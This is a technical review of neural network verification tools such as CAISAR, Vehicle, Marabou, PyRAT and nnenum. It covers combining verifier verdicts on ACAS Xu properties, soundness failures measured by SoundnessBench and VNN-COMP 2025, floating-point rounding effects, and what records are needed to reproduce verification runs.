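Today, CAISAR better suits an engineer who wants to compare several verifiers, while Vehicle suits someone who needs a proof about a whole system and can accept Marabou as the only verifier. VNN-LIB 2.0 should help Vehicle most if verifiers accept queries about several networks, because Vehicle's compiler can write such queries in that format without merging the networks. NeSAL, another specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues mention, has no implementation.

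| | DNNV | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property language | DNNP, embedded in Python | WhyML with machine-learning additions | Its own functional language |
| Typing | Python's, with no advance check of array sizes | Static types, with lengths as separate conditions | Static types that include array sizes |
| Verifiers it can call | 13 in 2021 | Nine tools, four of them neural network verifiers | Marabou only; exports VNN-LIB for others |
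| Several networks | Not in the published reduction | Yes, by merging them into one file | Yes, as separate networks in VNN-LIB 2.0 |
| Calculations before the network | On constants, in Python | Linear, added to the network file | Linear, if Vehicle can solve for the variables |
| Combination of answers | One verdict per property from each verifier | One verdict per goal from each verifier | One verdict per property, rebuilt from a stored plan |
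| Link to whole-system proofs | None published | None in the published examples | Export to Agda, later extended to other theorem provers |

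## How are verdicts from different verifiers combined?

The simplest way to combine verifiers is to give several of them the same goal and merge their verdicts. For example, an engineer who sends property 5 of ACAS Xu to Marabou and PyRAT, and gets a proof from one and a timeout from the other, has to decide what the two answers establish together. A platform can also divide a goal into parts and give each part to a different verifier, or use one verifier's results to make another's problem easier. CAISAR's developers have written about all three approaches since 2022, but as of version 5.0, CAISAR runs one verifier at a time and the user has to combine the results.

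### Several verifiers on one goal

Suppose that two sound verifiers, A and B, receive the same property. Their verdicts combine as follows:

| | B: proved | B: refuted | B: inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: proved** | Proved | Conflict | Proved |
| **A: refuted** | Conflict | Refuted, if a counterexample replays | Refuted, if the counterexample replays |
| **A: inconclusive** | Proved | Refuted, if the counterexample replays | Open |

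One proof or one replayed counterexample is enough to settle whether a property holds. A counterexample replays if the network violates the property when run on that input. An inconclusive verdict is not evidence either way; a timeout, for example, means only that the search was too slow. Counting votes would therefore be a mistake. On property 7, two of the three verifiers timed out and the third found a counterexample.

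In the ACAS Xu runs by Alberti and colleagues, Marabou reached a conclusive verdict on seven of the ten properties in the networks' own scale, and PyRAT on six. Together they settled eight, with seven proofs and one counterexample. nnenum settled all ten by itself, so the other verifiers only provide a cross-check on this benchmark. The nnenum runs took 160 seconds in total, while all three sets of runs, one after another, took about an hour. An engineer who only needs an answer can stop at the first conclusive verdict, but one who is preparing evidence has a reason to let the others finish, because stopping early would leave any conflict between verdicts undetected.

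CAISAR's manual limits each command to one prover. This contradicts what Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote in 2022, that CAISAR could already launch several solvers on one task and summarise which had succeeded. They expected this to be a key difference from DNNV, which does not combine answers. Girard-Satabin, in *[doc] A bit more detailed usage page*, an edit to the manual, described support for several provers as future work. In the source code, the verification function in CEA's *verification.mli* takes one prover and returns one answer for each goal. The instructions for version 5.0 in OCaml's registry still show a command with a single prover, and the release notes up to that version list no feature for running several.

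For their 2025 comparison, CAISAR's developers used scripts outside the platform. The scripts in *Artifact for CAV submission 169* call CAISAR once for each verifier, and another script tabulates the results. Platforms for ordinary software go further. According to AdaCore's *Alternative Provers*, the `--prover=all` option in GNATprove, a proof tool for Ada programs, selects four provers in a fixed order. CAISAR 4.0 made a similar script easier to write by adding queries and answers in JSON, but the script would still have to apply the rules in the table, including the one for conflicts.

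### When "proved" meets "refuted"

Two sound verifiers that analyse the same function cannot disagree. A conflict therefore means that one of them has a bug, or that they analysed different functions or different properties. CAISAR's developers have met such conflicts in their own experiments. The way to resolve one is to replay the counterexample:

1. Take only the input values from the verifier's answer.
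2. Check that they satisfy the precondition in the original requirement.
3. Run the original network on them, preferably in the software that the product will use.
4. Compare the result with the original postcondition, in the engineer's units.

If the network violates the property on the counterexample, the property is false for that network, however many verifiers reported "proved". The engineer should then find out why the proof was wrong and re-examine the same verifier's other proofs. If the network satisfies the property on the counterexample, the engineer can discard the counterexample. The proof is then only as strong as it was before the dispute, because another input might still violate the property.

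Two verifiers can disagree without either having made a mistake. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 3x and the property is that f(x) ≤ 0.3 whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.1. The property is true in exact arithmetic, but in 64-bit floating point 3 × 0.1 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which exceeds 0.3. A verifier that reasons about real numbers correctly reports "proved", even though running the network on x = 0.1 violates the property. The product computes in floating point, so the combined verdict should follow the counterexample.

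Rounding can also cause errors in the second step. In property 1, the lower limit on the aircraft's own speed is 0.45 on the network's scale. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.449999988, so converting a counterexample exactly on this limit for the network moves it about 0.00001 feet per second outside the permitted region. Whoever replays counterexamples needs to decide in advance how to treat such cases.

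The annual verification competition has made replay a formal rule. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero.

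The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so when tools disagree, they check the input supplied as proof by the tool that reported a violation. Suppose tool A reports "holds" and tool B reports "violated". The organisers run the network on B's input in onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files. If the output breaks the property, B gets 10 points and A loses 150. If the output does not break the property, or B supplies no valid input, A gets 10 points and B loses 150. Some tools' files left out the network's outputs or contained outputs that differed from onnxruntime's, so the organisers ignored the reported outputs and calculated their own.

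An assessor could adopt the replay of counterexamples but not the scoring. When B's counterexample fails, A still scores points even if the property is false at some other input. If every tool reports "holds", there is no counterexample to replay, so the verdict goes unchecked. The penalty does discourage guessing, since one wrong verdict cancels 15 correct ones, but a tool that guesses still gains on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. That threshold is sensible for a competition but too low for a collision-avoidance system.

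### Why a passed test is not a proof

The rules for combining verdicts assume that "proved" always means a proof. One of CAISAR's nine tools, the metamorphic tester AIMOS, only samples inputs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used it in 2022 to check whether the 45 ACAS Xu networks respond symmetrically. AIMOS mirrored one of the inputs and worked out the advisory that the network should give in the mirrored situation, where left and right change places. It then compared this with the network's answer. The averages over all 45 networks were:

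| Advisory before mirroring | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 89.7% |
| Weak left | 95.9% |
| Weak right | 99.6% |
| Strong left | 95.3% |
| Strong right | 99.8% |

The developers concluded that the networks had a low but noticeable sensitivity to the symmetry. The symmetry is also not exact, since every figure is below 100%, which means that for each advisory at least one network gave a wrong answer somewhere.

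Even if every figure had been 100%, AIMOS would not have proved anything. If one input in a million breaks a property, a tester that draws 10,000 inputs at random has about a 99% chance of missing every violation. AIMOS can therefore return only "refuted" or "inconclusive" in the table of verdicts.

CAISAR does not enforce the distinction between a passed test and a proof. In the source code, an answer has the same type whichever tool produced it, so a script that collects verdicts cannot tell the two apart from the verdict alone. The manual warns that some of the "provers" may not provide a logical proof, but whoever writes the script has to act on the warning.

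The same problem arises with tools that look more like verifiers. SobolBox, which finished last in VNN-COMP 2025, samples a network's inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and compares them with the property. Its developer describes its "unsat" verdict, meaning "no counterexample exists", as high-confidence but unsound. Under the competition's rules, that verdict earns the same 10 points as a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. NNV, another competitor, normally computes sound enclosures of the outputs, but it also has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The record "NNV: proved" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the method used.

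### Dividing a goal between verifiers

Verdicts on parts of a goal combine differently. A goal that is a conjunction holds only if every part holds. One refuted part refutes the whole goal, and an inconclusive part leaves it open unless another part is refuted. For example, suppose a goal covers 100 images. Marabou proves robustness for 60 and PyRAT for another 39, but both time out on the last one. The 99 proofs are valid for their own images, but the goal remains unproven.

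Combining provers is routine in ordinary software verification. Gerlach (2017), in *ACSL by Example and automatic provers*, described how his group verified a collection of C examples with Frama-C and Why3. A built-in simplifier proved some of the conditions these tools generated, and the group passed the rest to five automatic provers. A prover that fails on one condition can still prove another.

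CAISAR splits conjunctions but sends all the resulting goals to the verifier that the user named. With the `--goal` option, a user can send each named goal in a file to a different verifier in separate runs, but then has to keep track of which goals are still open.

Engineers can also divide the input region, but the parts may leave gaps that no verifier would detect. In property 1, the aircraft's own speed ranges from 1145 to 1200 feet per second. An engineer might give one verifier the range from 1145 to 1170 and another the range from 1171 to 1200. Both could correctly report "proved", but neither would have checked a speed of 1170.5. Someone therefore has to confirm that the parts cover the whole region.

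A third way to divide the work applies when one model feeds another. Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted this among CAISAR's ways of composing verifiers, and mentioned a confidential industrial benchmark that combined a neural network with a support vector machine. To prove that the pipeline g(f(x)) satisfies Q, an engineer can choose an intermediate condition R and prove two statements:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ R(f(x))

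for all y: R(y) ⇒ Q(g(y))

One verifier could handle the network f and another the support vector machine g. For the toy network f and g(y) = 2y, let R be the range 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. The first proof shows that f(x) stays in R, and the second shows that g(y) never exceeds 2 for any y in R.

R is hard to choose because the first proof fails if R is too strict and the second fails if it is too loose. In 2022, CAISAR's developers listed generating such subgoals automatically as a research topic. CAISAR now merges the models into one file and sends it to one verifier. This composes the models rather than the verifiers, contrary to the 2022 paper's description.

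### Passing one tool's results to another

Verifiers can also cooperate before either reaches a verdict. A common approach pairs a fast method that computes rough bounds with a slow one that searches exactly. The exact method is often mixed-integer programming (MIP), which solves linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit, one such variable indicates whether the unit is on or off.

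Before it tries these cases, a MIP solver usually lets the variable take any value between 0 and 1. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y then satisfies

y ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

so the estimate depends on how good the limits l and u are. Take the toy network and the property f(x) ≥ 0 for x between 0 and 2. On this range f(x) = x − y, where y is the output of the second unit and its input is z = x − 1. With careless limits of −100 and 100, the formula gives y ≤ (x + 99) / 2, so all the solver knows is that f(x) is at least −49.5. It has to split the problem into cases.

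A quick box calculation shows that z lies between −1 and 1. With these limits, the formula gives y ≤ x / 2, so f(x) ≥ x / 2, which is never negative. This completes the solver's proof without any splitting.

The final proof depends on both tools. If a bug in the first tool led it to report that z never exceeds 0, the MIP solver would take the second unit to be always off and conclude that f(x) = x. Without making any mistake of its own, it would then "prove" that f(x) ≥ x, which is false at x = 2, where f(x) = 1.

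α,β-CROWN already works in this way on smaller networks, according to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. It computes tight bounds for the inner layers and then passes them to a MIP formulation. Both steps belong to one tool, however, whose developers control how the bounds travel between them.

CAISAR's developers wanted to do the same across tools from different teams. In 2022 they gave three examples of what the platform might do:

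- use metamorphic transformations to divide the input region for a verifier
- call a reachability tool repeatedly with tighter bounds until its answer is precise enough
- turn the results of such a tool into targets for a test generator

None of these appears in the release notes up to version 5.0. One obstacle is that an answer in CAISAR's code is a verdict with optional text, or a list of verdicts for a dataset, with no dedicated place for bounds on hidden units. VNN-LIB 2.0 could help because its queries can refer to hidden layers. If both tools supported that part of the standard, a platform could add one tool's bounds as assertions in the other tool's query.

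### Choosing which verifier to run

The 2022 paper also proposed a reasoning engine that would learn from past runs which verifier to try on a new problem. Three years later, Alberti and colleagues described its heuristics as still under active development. These heuristics would record which verifier and configuration worked best for a given type of property, model and activation function, and start with that combination on similar problems.

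The records would have to be specific to each benchmark. PyRAT finished third overall in VNN-COMP 2025 and nnenum sixth, but nnenum ranked above PyRAT on ACAS Xu. The overall ranking favours PyRAT because it entered all the benchmarks and nnenum entered only 12. A bad suggestion would waste time, but it could not cause a false property to be reported as proved, as long as every tool on the list is sound.

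## How often are verifiers wrong, and what does their agreement show?

Under the rules for combining verdicts, a single proof is final, which is safe only if the verifier that produced it is sound. Developers can show on paper that a method is sound, but a bug in the program can still make it report "proved" for a false property. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows the right answer for most properties. The evidence comes from cases where verifiers contradicted each other and from benchmarks whose makers knew the answers in advance.

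### Ten ACAS Xu properties in two forms

Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to pose each of the ten ACAS Xu properties in two forms. One uses the network's own rescaled numbers and the original network file. The other uses feet, radians and feet per second, so CAISAR has to edit the network to include the rescaling. They tested each property on one of the 45 networks, with Marabou, its Python version maraboupy, PyRAT and nnenum, and averaged the times over three runs. Each cell gives the verdict on the original network, then the verdict on the edited one:

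| Property | Marabou | maraboupy | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crash / crash | proved / timeout | proved / proved | proved / proved |
| 2 | proved / crash | proved / timeout | proved / proved | proved / crash |
| 3 | timeout / crash | timeout / timeout | timeout / timeout | proved / proved |
| 4 | proved / crash | proved / **refuted** | proved / timeout | proved / proved |
| 5 | proved / crash | proved / **refuted** | timeout / timeout | proved / proved |
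| 6 | proved / crash | proved / timeout | proved / timeout | proved / crash |
| 7 | timeout / crash | timeout / timeout | timeout / timeout | refuted / crash |
| 8 | refuted / crash | refuted / timeout | timeout / timeout | refuted / refuted |
| 9 | proved / crash | proved / **refuted** | proved / timeout | proved / proved |
| 10 | proved / crash | **refuted** / **refuted** | proved / timeout | proved / proved |

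The tools reached 31 of a possible 40 conclusive verdicts on the original networks, but only 13 on the edited ones. Marabou failed on all ten edited networks because it cannot read the Concat operator that CAISAR inserts. It also crashed on property 1 in the original form, and the paper gives no reason. maraboupy can read Concat, but it timed out on six edited networks, after 32 minutes for property 6.

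PyRAT still proved properties 1 and 2 but timed out on four others it had proved before. nnenum crashed on three edited networks, which Alberti and colleagues attribute to a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files. On the other seven, it was hardly slower than before. The worst case was property 9, which took 9 seconds instead of 6.

In all nine cases where PyRAT or nnenum reached a verdict on both forms of a property, its two verdicts matched. This is modest evidence that CAISAR's rescaling is right. A badly wrong constant would probably have caused at least one mismatch, although a slightly wrong one might not have.

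### maraboupy's counterexamples

On the edited networks, maraboupy reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 within about five seconds each, although none should exist according to the original specification. Marabou, nnenum and maraboupy had all proved these properties on the original networks, and nnenum also proved them on the edited networks. Maraboupy also reported a counterexample to the edited version of property 10, which nnenum proved.

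The other conflict occurred on the original form of property 10, without an edited network. There, maraboupy reported a counterexample after 151 seconds, while Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum each reported a proof. Since maraboupy is a wrapper around Marabou, two versions of the same verifier contradicted each other.

Alberti and colleagues offer a possible explanation. While working on property 10, maraboupy issued warnings that its floating-point arithmetic was losing accuracy. The mismatch between CAISAR's 64-bit limits and the networks' 32-bit arithmetic may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the other verifiers started from the same 64-bit specification and proved the property. After investigating further, CAISAR's developers found an inconsistency between plain Marabou, which supports few ONNX operators, and maraboupy, which supports more. They reported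 it as issue 882 in Marabou's public tracker.

CAISAR replaces > with ≥, which can also produce false counterexamples, but nnenum's queries contain the same change and it still proved properties 4, 5, 9 and 10.

Replaying each counterexample on the original networks would take a fraction of a second and show whether it is real, but Alberti and colleagues do not report doing so. The replays would probably fail, which would mean that maraboupy raised false alarms. False alarms do not make a verifier unsound, but an engineer who relied on maraboupy alone and did not replay its counterexamples would reject the edited network on four properties and might retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it.

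### A single verdict on two chained networks

The same caution applies to CAISAR's composition test. The specification changes each value in a dataset row by up to 0.01, passes the result through two networks in sequence, and requires the second network to prefer class 1. Marabou could not run because of the missing operators, and PyRAT and nnenum timed out after an hour. maraboupy reported "Invalid", which Alberti and colleagues write was "most likely by finding a counterexample", so they do not seem to have examined one.

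The only conclusive verdict therefore came from the tool whose other counterexamples were in dispute, and no other verifier confirmed or contradicted it. That verdict may well be correct, because the specification as printed requires class 1 for every row, whatever its label. A single row that the networks place in another class would make the specification false, even with the row's values unchanged. An engineer could check this by running the two networks on the unchanged dataset.

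### Networks with hidden counterexamples

A false proof is harder to detect than a false alarm because it provides no counterexample to replay. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou's developers reported proofs for every question in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no competitor refuted any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

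Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) described that case in *SoundnessBench* and built a test to catch others like it. They trained 26 small networks, each with ten planted counterexamples, on random inputs with random labels. They trained each network to give the wrong label at one chosen point near the edge of the allowed region and, everywhere else, to withstand attempts to change its answer.

Zhou and colleagues then searched for the planted points with strong automated attacks, one of which took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that these attacks missed. In the two networks they examined closely, the counterexamples lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from an input with the right label, which helps explain why they are hard to find. Any verifier that reports "proved" on one of these 206 questions is wrong.

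They ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per question. Converted from the published percentages, the numbers of false proofs were:

| Verifier | False proofs | Questions it could run |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
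| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

PyRAT's clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because PyRAT returned no verdict on any of the 186 questions and so found none of the counterexamples. It did prove some ordinary questions that Zhou and colleagues had mixed in.

All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT concerned networks with average pooling, which slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it at each step. Both verifiers compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

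Marabou's 2023 errors occurred on networks with transformers or with the tanh activation function. Its developers suspect that the errors come from Marabou's link to the quadratic-programming part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

These figures do not estimate how often verifiers err on ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues designed the questions to be as misleading as possible. No verifier made a mistake on their plain networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU. The errors clustered in less common operations, where the code is newer and less tested.

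### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP covers far more questions, but its organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025 they also found that a counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that counts a counterexample only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it, and one that also counts it if it comes within 0.000001 of doing so.

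The change left some tools' records untouched and damaged others. This table shows how many proofs each tool lost in the main track when the organisers allowed the small tolerance:

| Tool | Proofs counted with no tolerance | Lost with the tolerance | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 12 | 0.9% |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 382 | 34% |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 2 | 0.2% |
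| CORA | 926 | 18 | 1.9% |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0% |
| NNV | 747 | 19 | 2.5% |

SobolBox has large losses because it only samples inputs. All 19 of NNV's losses came from a benchmark of large image classifiers, possibly because NNV has a probabilistic method for networks of that size. All of NeuralSAT's and CORA's losses came from a set of 50 questions, based on the idea of SoundnessBench, in which every property is false.

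The results on those 50 questions show that a competition score can be a poor guide to soundness. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to all 50, while NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, so all 30 proofs must be wrong. Without the tolerance, the organisers gave α,β-CROWN full marks but also awarded 10 points for each false proof, so some properties counted as both true and false. Applying the tolerance cut NeuralSAT's score on the set from 420 to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700.

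The shares in the table could be too low, because some false proofs go unnoticed. They could also be too high, because a counterexample that only comes within 0.000001 of breaking a property may not break it. PyRAT's two lost proofs may be correct for this reason.

Benchmarks with known answers are a fairer test of verifiers. One benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles as small ReLU networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT answered 59, nnenum 44 and NNV 18, with no mistakes. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 questions in the full ACAS Xu benchmark, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Those questions include property 3 on all 45 networks, so α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also settled that property, which only nnenum proved in CAISAR's experiment.

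Newer figures may already exist, since *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next edition's results to be presented in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. Kaulen and colleagues had proposed that future editions consider scoring against the correct answers where the organisers know them in advance.

### Errors that come from rounding

A verifier with no bugs can still prove a property that the deployed network violates. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on exact real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the results the deployed program can produce. They argue that current verifiers offer only theoretical soundness.

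The difference arises because computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 64-bit arithmetic correctly gives 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0, because it cannot represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24 under the usual rule. If a 64-bit program adds up 512 ones, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it again, it gets 512. If it starts with 2^53, adds the ones and then subtracts 2^53, it gets 0, because each sum is rounded back to 2^53.

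Szász and colleagues used such sums to build a hidden switch into a digit classifier. They added a few extra units so that the network worked normally in one computing environment and gave wrong answers in another. Its accuracy was 98.11% in the intended environment and 0.11% when the switch was triggered. Small changes in the set-up could be enough to trigger it. One version, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

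They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have proved robustness for none of them. The results depended on the type of switch:

- **Precision.** Every verifier reported at least one false proof when the switch depended on a precision other than the verifier's own.
- **An easy test of order.** Every verifier detected the problem.
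- **A harder test of order.** Verifiers based on DeepPoly and DeepZ, two methods of computing bounds, detected the problem. The others, including β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, did not.
- **The hardest test of order.** No verifier detected the problem, although none of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered this switch either.

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder test to luck, because they proved that the methods give no guarantee there. They did not test PyRAT, Marabou or nnenum. An attacker would have to insert these switches, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often an honestly trained network behaves differently from what was proved about it.

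Rounding can also break a property without any attacker. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, returning 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

One response is to verify the program code instead of the network file. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers that do this for C programs, whereas CAISAR calls network verifiers for its proofs. The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about a fifth of their conclusive verdicts were wrong. They also struggled with anything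 larger than a single layer, so at present they are a poor way to check another verifier's verdict on a whole network.

Proofs about deployed networks could become reliable if developers kept more of the computing environment constant. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision and order of addition as the deployed program, and if that order never changes. An aircraft computer running one fixed program on one processor might meet these conditions more easily than a server with graphics cards.

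### What a second proof is worth

Alberti and colleagues argue that comparing several verifiers on one specification helps build a case that a program is correct. How much it helps depends on whether the verifiers' errors are independent.

Suppose that each of two verifiers reports "proved" for 1% of the false properties it receives. This rate is an assumption, but it is not an extreme one. On SoundnessBench, which is deliberately hard, the rate was about 5% for α,β-CROWN's activation-splitting mode and 14% for the 2023 version of Marabou. If the two verifiers err independently, both will wrongly prove a given false property with probability

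0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

so the second verifier makes a false proof a hundred times less likely. Now suppose that a tenth of each verifier's errors come from a cause that affects both. The shared errors always coincide, and the rest coincide only by chance:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108, or 0.11%

The second verifier is still useful, since it reduces the risk about ninefold, but the risk is eleven times higher than the independent calculation suggests. Adding a third verifier affected by the same cause barely helps:

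| Share of errors with a common cause | Two verifiers both wrong | Three verifiers all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

With enough verifiers, only the common causes remain, so removing one of those does more good than adding another tool.

An assessor will usually want to know the chance that a property is false given that the verifiers have proved it, which also depends on how many properties were false to begin with. If one in ten properties is false and the verifiers prove every true one, a single proof is wrong about 0.11% of the time. Two agreeing proofs are wrong 0.012% of the time if a tenth of errors share a cause, and 0.0011% of the time if none do.

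SoundnessBench shows that verifiers' errors can be far from independent. In their activation-splitting modes, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false proofs on the same 10 of the 206 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on about 0.5 questions on average. The errors coincided because both verifiers relied on auto_LiRPA, even though different teams developed them.

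CAISAR supports α,β-CROWN but not NeuralSAT, so its users cannot combine this particular pair. They still have to consider other common causes:

- **The solver library.** α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi for some benchmarks, nnenum can use it as an option, and Marabou's 2023 errors may have come from its link to Gurobi. A bug in Gurobi could affect all three.
- **The reading of the network file.** ONNX describes some operators loosely, so two developers can make the same wrong guess about what an operator does. Their verifiers would then agree about a function that the product does not compute.
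- **The platform's translation.** A mistake by CAISAR, such as the unconverted limit of 1500 in the earlier example, reaches every verifier, and so does a mistake in an edited network.
- **The model of arithmetic.** Verifiers that all treat the network as a function on real numbers will all miss a violation caused by rounding.

Engineers can use this list to choose verifiers for a cross-check. PyRAT and nnenum are a better pair than α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, even though those two finished higher in the 2025 competition. PyRAT and nnenum come from different institutions, and when nnenum runs with the free solver GLPK instead of Gurobi, there is no documented library in which one bug would mislead both.

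Changing the verifier doesn't fix a translation error, so at least one run should bypass CAISAR. For ACAS Xu property 1, an engineer can write the VNN-LIB query by hand in about a dozen lines and give it to nnenum with the original network file. If nnenum proves the property, and PyRAT also proves it through CAISAR from the version in feet, a translation mistake could have gone unnoticed only if the engineer made a similar one by hand. The engineer should recalculate the converted limits from the training records, because reusing CAISAR's values would copy any error in them.

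## Can an assessor rerun the analysis and get the same answer?

An assessor can repeat a run with the same tools or confirm its result with different ones. If the same verifier with the same options returns the same verdict, the engineer's record is complete, but the verdict may still be wrong. For example, repeating Marabou's runs on the vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2023 would probably have produced the same false proofs. Repeating a run does catch more ordinary mistakes, such as a network retrained after the proof or a verdict copied from the wrong log.

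### What the record has to contain

*Artifact for CAV submission 169*, the replication package for CAISAR's ACAS Xu experiments, includes a command for rerunning one query. For property 6 and PyRAT, with shorter file paths, it is:

```
caisar verify acasxu.why -D model_filename:ACAS_1_1.onnx \
  --goal :P6 --prover PyRAT --prover-altern ACAS -t 120s -m 8GB
```

This command sets the specification file, the network, the goal, the verifier, a saved group of verifier options called `ACAS`, a time limit of 120 seconds and a memory limit of 8 GB. `-D` supplies the network's name at run time, so the specification file does not identify the network. The package uses network 1_1 for properties 1 to 6 and a different network for each of the other four. An entry such as "property 7: refuted" is therefore useless unless the engineer also records that it concerns network 1_9.

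The command omits several things that can change the verdict. One is the content of the files, since someone could save a retrained network under the old name. File hashes, like those in Vehicle's cache, would reveal the change. CAISAR's release notes mention no such feature, so its users should calculate the hashes themselves.

The ONNX version matters too, because the meaning of an operator can change from one operator set to the next, and a verifier that ignored the version could analyse the wrong function. For example, Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Given a 1 × 2 × 2 array of zeros and default settings, it returns 0.25 for each element under operator set 11, which treats all four numbers as one group, and 0.5 under operator set 13, which treats each row of two as a group.

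Roy and colleagues stress that users need to record both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which they say are "sometimes omitted in current practice". Archiving the query and the network file preserves both versions if the query uses VNN-LIB 2.0. A version 1.0 query does not state its own version, so the engineer has to note it separately.

A verifier's name and version number may not be enough to identify it. The artifact's instructions refer to Marabou, but the command for it uses maraboupy, and the two gave different results on property 10. Kaulen and colleagues give the exact commit, which identifies one state of the source code, for most of the tools in VNN-COMP 2025, including PyRAT and nnenum. For α,β-CROWN, they link to a separate repository made only for reproducing the competition results. The record should also state the floating-point precision, since α,β-CROWN can use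 either 32-bit or 64-bit.

### What CAISAR provides

CAISAR covers part of this list. The rest falls to the engineer:

| Item | What CAISAR provides | What the engineer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A WhyML file | The full command, including values set with `-D` |
| Network | An ONNX copy of any edited network, with `--onnx-out-dir` | Hashes of the original and edited files |
| CAISAR and Why3 | Numbered releases; a Nix environment | The versions of both |
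| Verifier | Its name, path and version, detected on the machine | The commit, any patches and the version of any solver library |
| Verifier options | A configuration file with named alternatives | A copy of that file |
| Number precision | 64-bit constants in the specification | The precision in which the verifier computes |
| Limits | Options for time and memory | The limits used, even if they are the defaults |
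| Hardware | Nothing listed in the release notes | Processor, memory and graphics card |

The configuration file `caisar-detection-data.conf` holds option groups such as `ACAS`, and a user who edits one of them changes every later run without changing the command. CAISAR 5.0 also translates the `prover-precision` setting into different options for each verifier, and a later release could translate it differently. Engineers should therefore also archive the logged command that started the verifier.

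Saving CAISAR's JSON queries and answers for every run would give an assessor a record that a script can compare with a rerun.

CAISAR's developers also distribute it as a Docker image, a snapshot of a complete software environment that should behave the same way on another machine of the same type. However, an image's name can later refer to a different snapshot. The instructions on OCaml's registry page for an early release are to download `laiser/caisar:pub`, a label without a version number. People who follow them a year apart may get different software, so the record should include the image's hash.

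Nix is stricter because its newer package format, the flake, normally comes with a lock file that fixes the exact revision of every dependency. CAISAR has been available as a flake since version 1.0, and its developers have built the Docker image from the Nix environment since version 3.0. According to Alberti and colleagues, the Nix distribution is still experimental and includes CAISAR, Marabou and the verifiers written in Python. Users must add anything else themselves and register it with `caisar config -d`.

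### Working through the public artifact

The replication package is on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, with a hash for checking the download. The download is 262 kilobytes, but the installed environment takes about 35 gigabytes. The package contains a recipe for a Docker image, along with scripts, patches and some test data. The build fetches the rest from the internet and takes 15 to 20 minutes on a fast laptop. The developers tested the recipe on Linux with Docker 26 and later.

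A build from such a recipe fails if any of the hundreds of downloaded components disappears. If the recipe does not fix a component's version, a later build may contain a newer one. An engineer who wants to use such an environment as certification evidence should build the image once and archive all 35 gigabytes.

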